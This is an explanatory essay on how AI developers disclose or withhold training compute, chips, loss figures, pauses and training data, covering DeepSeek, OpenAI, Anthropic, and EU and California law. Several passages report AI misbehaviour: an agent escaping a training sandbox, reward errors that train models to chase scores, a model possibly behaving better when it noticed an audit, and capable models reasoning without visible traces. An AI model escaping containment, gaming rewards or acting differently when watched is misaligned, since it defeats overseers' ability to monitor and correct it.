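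Press coverage compared the figures with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training foundation models had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. Gregory Allen (2025), who studies AI policy at the Washington think tank CSIS, called such comparisons unfair in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House committee, because V3's $5.576 million covered only the final, successful run. Allen slightly overstated what the figure left out, since DeepSeek did count the 5,000 GPU hours of post-training.

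Allen cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times V3's published cost of $5.6 million, but both figures could be correct, because DeepSeek never said that $5.6 million was all it had spent. A company can do a cheap final run on a small part of its chips, and the V3 cluster would have been about 4 percent of the estimated total.

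### Whether the chips were H800s

Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, but never H100s. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek would be confessing to a violation of American law if it said it had trained on H100s. A company that had used H100s would therefore have a strong reason to claim it had used H800s, so DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s should hardly change a sceptic's mind on its own.

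V3's design is better evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek did extensive engineering to work around slow connections, such as reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processors for moving data. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Allen cites, took this as a strong sign that the company had used H800s. Few companies would do such difficult work just to support a false story. Allen agreed that DeepSeek probably had many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, but he noted that it could still have had H100s as well. Some Chinese media had reported that it used H100s for R1.

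In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because illegally obtained H100s would have raised questions about its sales.

Evidence from a critic of both companies later supported the H800 account. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary about records of Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), he attributed R1's performance to what Nvidia called "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Moolenaar was trying to show that Nvidia had helped a Chinese rival, so he had no reason to protect DeepSeek's story. But the V3 report contains almost the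 same phrase, and Nvidia may have been repeating it, so the records of technical help are stronger evidence than the quotation.

DePue's fingerprint also fits the V3 disclosure, but it does not distinguish H800s from H100s. DeepSeek probably trained V3 on H800s. It is still disputed whether DeepSeek also had smuggled H100s and, if so, what it used them for.

DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that it had A100s, but this is weak evidence of whether it would admit to a violation. A Chinese company could have bought A100s legally before the controls of October 2022, and Reuters had already reported that DeepSeek operated a cluster of them.

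### What DeepSeek told *Nature* about its data

OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that V3's base model, on which R1 was built, had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include OpenAI's answers in the last phase of pre-training.

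The denial concerns only reasoning examples, and the description concerns only the base model's data. Neither covers the about 200,000 R1 training examples for tasks other than reasoning, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek took some of these from the set it used to fine-tune V3.

DeepSeek did not publish the data, so the referees could judge only whether its account was plausible. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told the journal's news team that he could not be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. Other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 reassured him, because they suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

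The reproductions rebut the argument that R1 was too good for DeepSeek to have made it without copying another model's answers. They cannot show whether DeepSeek did copy, because a company may copy answers to save time even when it could manage without them. The compute check does not help either, because processing a page written by ChatGPT takes about as many chip-hours as processing one written by a person.

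### When silence counts as evidence

DeepSeek chose what to disclose, so a reader should also ask what it withheld. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the withheld evidence is unfavorable. Their theory applies to a seller who can show or hide evidence about a product but cannot fake it.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of developer, whose logs account for 90, 60 and 30 percent of their chip time, respectively. A regulator knows that every developer has a log but can see it only if the developer discloses it. The regulator trusts each developer in proportion to the percentage it expects the log to show.

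If nobody discloses, the regulator expects the average, 60. The developer at 90 can do better by showing its log. The silent developers are then those at 60 and 30, and the regulator expects 45 from them, so the developer at 60 shows its log too. The developer at 30 gains nothing by showing its log, but everyone now knows that a silent developer is at 30. In effect, every developer has disclosed, although no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

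Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the audience is unsure whether the evidence exists. Suppose that half of the developers in each group have no usable log. The developers at 90 and 60 who have logs still disclose them. But the silent group now includes developers at 90 and 60 who have no usable log, so the regulator expects the group to average 52.5. A developer whose log shows 30 can therefore gain 22.5 points of trust by staying silent.

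An outsider could be fairly sure that DeepSeek had logs for V3's final run, because engineers need them to manage a cluster. But they could not know whether DeepSeek also had logs of H100 use or abandoned runs, or a dataset of OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek's silence about such records would be expected both if they did not exist and if they existed and were damaging.

Developers may also stay silent to protect secrets. In the three-developer example, suppose every developer has a log, but showing it gives away secrets worth 20 points. The developer at 60 would net only 40 by disclosing, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent with the developer at 30. Unravelling can therefore stop after the best developer has disclosed.

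DeepSeek disclosed methods that competitors can use permanently. Sun said that almost all work in 2025 on trial-and-error training of language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek gained influence and publicity in return, so the disclosure may have been worthwhile. Disclosing any use of H100s would have been much worse for the company, since it could have led to sanctions.

Grossman and Milgrom's result also depends on the audience being able to check what the seller shows. If a developer at 30 could write a log showing 90, the regulator would have no reason to trust any log. Outsiders can't check most of the V3 disclosure. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so no outside cloud company had bills that could confirm the chip-hours. Publishing in *Nature* made lying riskier, because a journal can retract a paper, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

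### The missing figures for V4

DeepSeek published much less about the training of V4, which it released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the numbers of parameters and tokens, but its sections on infrastructure and pre-training contain no chip count, chip-hours or cost. The Standard (2026) noted at the time that the company had not disclosed which processors it used. Huawei said that its chips had handled part of V4-Flash's training, according to a news report by Baptista. Huawei's claim is compatible with the Blackwell fingerprint that DePue later found in the model's starting weights.

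DeepSeek's account of its training data was also vague. In the model's technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) mentions public and licensed sources and a small amount of user input. The Decoder points out that the V4 paper names no specific datasets or licence sources.

DeepSeek left out the chip-hours, but readers can still estimate the compute. The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V4-Pro's pre-training. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting the later rounds of training.

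Leaving out the chip-hours hid how fast the chips had worked. With that figure, anyone could have repeated the V3 calculation, and a speed per chip well above V3's 340 trillion FLOP per second would have suggested newer hardware. DeepSeek would have risked revealing the type of chip even without naming it.

DeepSeek had published chip-hours for two earlier models, so readers knew that it kept such records, and Dye's uncertainty does little to excuse the silence about V4. But DeepSeek had been under public accusation since February, and even a company using only permitted chips might have decided that any statement about hardware would bring more trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company would stay silent 40 percent of the time if it had used permitted chips and 95 percent of the time if it had used banned ones. A reader who had thought there was a 20 percent chance of banned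 chips should then have raised that to about 37 percent. That increase is a reason to look further, but it is much too weak to support an accusation.

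## Labs' figures and statements on limits and pauses in training

DeepSeek stopped publishing chip-hours while it was facing accusations. Late in 2026, two American developers released internal measurements they had long kept secret. OpenAI wanted developers to agree on limits for future models, which would require each developer to show the others how far its training had progressed.

### A limit measured in perplexity

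On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would relax these limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

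Their suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had argued for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. For each token in a test text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

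perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to the four tokens of a test. Its average loss would be 0.83 and its perplexity 2.30, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.9 gives 2.46.

OpenAI publishes its models' loss, which it calls log-perplexity. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. He proposes that developers pause at an agreed point, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring.

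The release let outsiders estimate how fast OpenAI was progressing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the published figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. If the recent rate continued, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

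### Choosing the test text

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Another developer's model might do worse than OpenAI's on that code but better on novels.

The score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a 1,000-byte passage add up to 250 nats. If the passage has 250 tokens, the average loss is 1.0. If another model has the same total loss but divides the passage into 200 longer tokens, its average is 1.25, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score of 0.36 bits per byte. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for the company's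 switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o.

Labs would need a common test to apply a shared limit, and a public test text would soon end up in training data. A model has almost no loss on a passage it has memorised, so memorising 4 percent of the test would lower its average loss by about 4 percent. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 3.8 percent lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model. A small leak of the test into training data could therefore be mistaken for the progress from one model to the next.

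A limit also gives developers a reason to want a bad score. A company that knew the test text could remove similar material from its training data, which would raise its model's loss on the test and perhaps do little harm to the product.

A secret text avoids both problems, but someone has to keep it. OpenAI keeps the current one, and outsiders cannot verify its scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, received permission to use the text and reported a loss of 0.819 on it for its MAI-2 base model. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the access a special case, according to thezvi. A less friendly rival would have to give OpenAI its model or persuade OpenAI to share the text.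 An outside auditor could hold the model and the text if both companies trusted it.

A test written after training would need less secrecy. The developer could publish a hash of its weights on Monday, and an examiner could test the model on texts people wrote on Tuesday. The developer could not have trained on those texts or filtered their exact contents out of the training data. Tuesday's texts might be unusually easy, so the examiner would also need to score an older model on them for comparison. The examiner would still have to confirm that the tested model matched the published hash.

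### Anthropic's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI's release and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued against basing a limit on loss.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measured its models on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which may favour Claude. The scores below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply.

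| Model | Loss, in its developer's units | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect what a model gains after pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit needs an upper bound because a developer has to show that its model is not too capable.

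Pachocki had already conceded part of this, and he proposed using loss alongside other measurements. Loss still has an advantage as an early warning because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. They could change how quickly the size of the updates shrinks towards the end of pre-training, or add a second training objective. Either change can worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers never use the raw pre-trained model, so a bad score does the company almost no harm. To get a bad score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, which auditors are more likely to notice.

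Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training to push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for just one can train a model to chase scores or misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan admits. Fable was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Stronger pre-trained models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's prediction about developers is more convincing than his claim that the result would be less safe.

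Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its objections might be self-serving. But Kaplan wants any limit to include a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best released model scores three points higher than OpenAI's, so a limit on the index might stop Anthropic first, although OpenAI's unreleased model has no published score.

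Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their rules on frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has argued for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the disclosure supported a position it already held. Outsiders have no records they could use to check the disclosure.

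Rivals can use the compute formula to infer something about the models' design even from this vague figure. If one of these models trained on 30 trillion tokens, it had at most about 560 billion active parameters. From the figure, which Anthropic cannot withdraw, rivals also learned that they could reach the frontier with less computing than many had assumed. This is encouraging for a developer short of chips.

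### Evidence that a run did not take place

OpenAI has also made claims about training it did not do. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. Altman and Brockman later cited this pause as a decision OpenAI had made "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next large pre-training run by at least six weeks.

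| Pause | What the company published | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The length, and that the pause covered some reinforcement learning | Nothing about which jobs stopped |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | The dates, the reason and the general scope | Release dates, which do not show what the chips were doing |
| Anthropic, November to January | The delay, the reason and the planned new start | An earlier mention of a delay in its share prospectus |

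techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The prospectus makes the claim somewhat more credible, because investors can sue over false statements in it. It shows that Anthropic had told them of a delay of more than a month by 26 October, but it does not show what was running in the data centres. The delay is also only partial, since smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

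A developer could do a great deal of hidden computation during a short pause. In 11 days, 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilisation, could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the compute of the invented run in the first section. Just 5 percent of those chips could do a sixth of that run in the same time. To prove that it had paused, a developer would therefore have to account for nearly all its chips, including any it rented.

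A large fall in electricity use would support a company's claim that it has paused training. But electricity use might not fall much during a real pause, because the company can use idle training chips to answer customers' questions. A list of permitted jobs that accounts for all the chip time during the pause, checked against a cloud company's own records, would be better evidence. Sealed records made by the chips could support the same calculation without showing every job to a rival.

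Checkpoints offer a second test of whether a run has paused. Before stopping, the developer could publish a hash of the weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data. When the run resumed, an inspector could repeat the first few updates from that checkpoint and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. They would not match if the developer had secretly continued the run during the pause and kept the result. The test would miss a separate model trained on other chips, as well as lessons from experiments, which need not leave any trace in the weights.

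All these checks need an exact definition of what has stopped. The terms "some" reinforcement learning and "most capable" models are too vague for an inspector to check against a list of jobs. Anthropic's new rule for finished models is even harder to verify. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety research. Chip records could show that the model was running, but not the purpose of the research.

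### How rivals may respond

Publishing figures could calm a rival that had overestimated its competitor, or alarm one that had thought itself ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

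Suppose everyone knows that one team leads by Δ and has safety level s. The follower can overtake it by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety.

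Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the risk increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Solving their model for two teams shows how much this depends on the situation.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

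Risk is lowest in both rows when teams don't know how good any model is, but developers already know roughly how good their own models are. Publishing that information moves them from the middle column to the last one. This raises the risk in the first row, where each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. It lowers the risk in the second row, where teams mind losing less, because a trailing team will often let a team with a clear lead win safely.

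*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, addresses the same question with a more general model, in which chance also affects who wins. In this model, more information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the conditions. Neither paper therefore supports a general rule that developers should publish or hide their position.

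Rivals can learn more from the loss curves about how fast each company is progressing than about who is ahead, because the two companies use different units. Anthropic's capability index is more revealing because it shows a narrow gap between the best released models, which is the dangerous case in Armstrong's model. Chinese developers are further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they trail by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not learn from American work. They can learn what is possible from a loss figure, but not how to achieve it.

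So far, the visible response to OpenAI's release has been more disclosure, from Microsoft within days and from Anthropic within two weeks. The prospectus mentioned Anthropic's delay nearly a month before Pachocki published anything, so the delay was not a response to the release. Some commentators have called on Google to release its figures too. OpenAI will also find it harder to stop publishing figures, because readers may now take a missing figure as a sign of a large advance.

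Armstrong's teams cannot make agreements, whereas Altman and Brockman want developers to publish measurements in support of one. A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did needs to know whether they have. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI could not learn this from a rival's loss curve, because a company with strong safeguards and one with none could produce the same curve.

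## Laws and courts that compel disclosure of training data

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which measurements to publish. Developers have less choice about training data in the European Union and California, where the law requires them to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Courts can go further and let a developer's opponents in a lawsuit search the data itself in private.

### Two kinds of public summary

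The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training.

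Developers report dataset size on the form only in deliberately broad ranges. For text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek's V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro, with 33 trillion, would both fall in the top range. This limits what else a rival could infer about a model. A rival who knew that a model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could infer from the top range only that it had fewer than 200 billion active parameters.

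Developers must name and link to "large" public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 percent of all the public data they used of that type, such as text or video. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that share. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A downloadable collection of 200,000 pirated books among those datasets, at 100,000 words per book, would come to only about 27 billion tokens. The developer could therefore leave out the collection's name and cover it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

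For pages that the developer collected itself, it must report on the form the names of its crawlers (programs that download web pages), the dates of collection and the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list leaves out pages from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, so a newspaper's domain would not appear if its articles reached the model only through Common Crawl.

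California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It lists twelve topics that a "high-level summary" of training data must address, but it provides no template and sets no required level of detail.

| | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges per type of content | Number of "data points", in general ranges |
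| Sources | Names of large public datasets; top 10 percent of crawled domains | "Sources or owners" of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect owners who opt out | Whether the data includes protected works |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
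| Data written by AI | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU's question about AI-written data is relevant to the distillation dispute because a company that trained on Claude's answers and offered its model in Europe would have to name Claude or publish a false statement.

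### What a reader can learn from the summaries

OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted training data summaries under California's AB 2013 by January 2026. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. At that time, California's attorney general had not issued guidance on the law or enforced it. Any enforcement would probably rely on a separate law against unfair competition.

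Such a summary is of little use to an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she may learn a dataset's name and collection period, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A statement that the data includes public web pages, some of them under copyright, would be true of nearly every large model, so it should hardly change her estimate of whether any particular drawing was used.

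Website owners can check the European summary a little further, because their servers record which crawlers visited and when. If a developer lists a site that its crawler never visited, the owner has reason to ask where the copy came from. If the crawler visited a site that isn't listed, the omission may have an innocent explanation, such as the site falling outside the top 10 percent or the developer discarding its pages before training. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

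The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. It will not check whether a model was trained on a specific work, so an author cannot ask it to look for her book.

### What the Commission can demand in confidence

Since it began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request a developer's technical documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. For most developers, the documentation must cover where the data came from, how they filtered it and how much compute they used. The Commission could, for example, request the full list of crawled domains and compare it with the published top 10 percent. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

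If those answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if necessary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

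The regulation's list does not mention training data. The same access that an employee has might include it, but a developer could argue that the data is not part of the model. A request for information under Article 91 looks like the legally safer way to get it.

Secrecy rules bind the outside experts, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous twelve months. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer can see redacted versions of the evidence. Normally only outside lawyers and experts whom the developer names may read the unredacted file, including other companies' secrets. These lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The arrangement resembles the closed inspectorate that Carnegie and Carson recommend, but adds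 the power to demand documents. The public would learn the Commission's finding but would have to trust its account of the data.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. A day later it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It asked a federal court to stop the state from demanding more.

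LawAI defines a trade secret as information that a company has kept from its competitors and that gives it an advantage because they don't have it. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. A trade secret can last forever, but its owner has no exclusive right once the information is public. If someone steals and publishes the secret, a court can award damages but can't make the information secret again. A company can show the same information to a regulator or a judge under a duty of confidentiality without losing protection.

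In its *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that its data sources, the amounts it uses and its cleaning methods are trade secrets. A developer of a legal model, for example, might find useful documents on a website its rivals overlooked. If it had to name the site, the rivals could collect the same documents. xAI also argued that ordinary customers judge a model by its performance and have no use for a list of datasets, so disclosure would mainly benefit competitors.

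The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had known that the government might disclose it.

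xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Its claim to have expected secrecy is therefore stronger for the first two models.

xAI made two further claims. It said the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish statements it would rather not make, and that the law is too vague to follow. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives an example from the complaint: a developer cannot tell whether it may name "the Internet" as a source or has to list particular court websites.

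California replied that the law does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), it also argued that the law covers only factual, commercial information and gives developers enough guidance.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He thought xAI's vagueness claim was premature.

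xAI came closest on free speech. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more easily than political speech. California would still have to show that the law directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The judge did not believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demands too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires.

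xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. It argued that courts should be less strict with laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI.

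A wrong ruling for xAI would delay disclosure to the public, but if a court wrongly let California force xAI to disclose a real trade secret, xAI could at best win money later. That is a good reason to let a company prove to a judge in private that its information is a trade secret before it has to publish it. Sokhansanj notes that another California law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

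The other developers' summaries weaken xAI's claim that complying must reveal secrets. But they may have been easy to write because they contain so little. If California accepts that level of detail, the summaries will pose little risk to xAI and be of little use to authors. The constitutional question becomes serious only if the attorney general insists on more detail.

### Searching OpenAI's data in private

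To support its claim, xAI cited a September 2024 order in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other authors. The order protected OpenAI's training data from publication but let the authors' side search it.

The authors' lawyers and approved experts could enter a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office after showing identification, signing a visitors' log and agreeing to confidentiality terms. OpenAI supplied a computer with no internet connection. Visitors could not bring phones, cameras or other recording devices. They could take notes but could not copy the training data into them.

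OpenAI provided two virtual machines to The New York Times and the Daily News, which had brought similar lawsuits in New York. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on someone else's hardware. The newspapers' lawyers and experts could install their own search programs on the machines. They spent more than 150 hours looking for their articles in the training data in the first weeks of November 2024.

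On 14 November OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers told the court that they could no longer use the recovered files to show where their articles had been used, and that their experts had to repeat a week's work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

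OpenAI disputed this account. It said that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, that the change had affected a drive meant for temporary storage, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost. An outsider could not easily tell which version was right, because OpenAI owned the machine and its records.

The newspapers could have limited the damage by publishing a hash of their results every evening, which would have exposed any later change. A hash cannot restore a lost file, so they would also have needed an encrypted backup with a neutral party, such as a court-appointed expert. When inspectors work on the other side's machine, its owner may also be able to watch their searches and learn which claims they are preparing. The Commission's power to have logging switched off would help prevent this surveillance but not the loss of files.

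Inspectors can search only data that still exists. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 listed two datasets called Books1 and Books2, with 67 billion tokens between them. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had deleted both in 2022, before book authors sued the company, and said it was no longer using them. A search of the remaining files could not show which books the deleted datasets had contained.

### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

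An inspector can quickly find an exact copy of an article in a dataset by using a program to look up every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in an index of the dataset. An article of 1,000 words has 988 such runs. A single match may come from a quotation on another website, but hundreds of matches in the right order almost certainly come from a copy.

The same search fails if someone has replaced every tenth word in the copy, because no run of 13 words is left unchanged. She could search for shorter runs, but then common phrases would produce many false matches.

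Even a perfect search of the files could not have proved that OpenAI's models never trained on an article, because the newspapers had no record, cryptographic or otherwise, showing that the files were complete. To show that a model did train on an article, they needed only a copy of it in a dataset and a log or witness connecting that dataset to the model.

### Asking the model what it has seen

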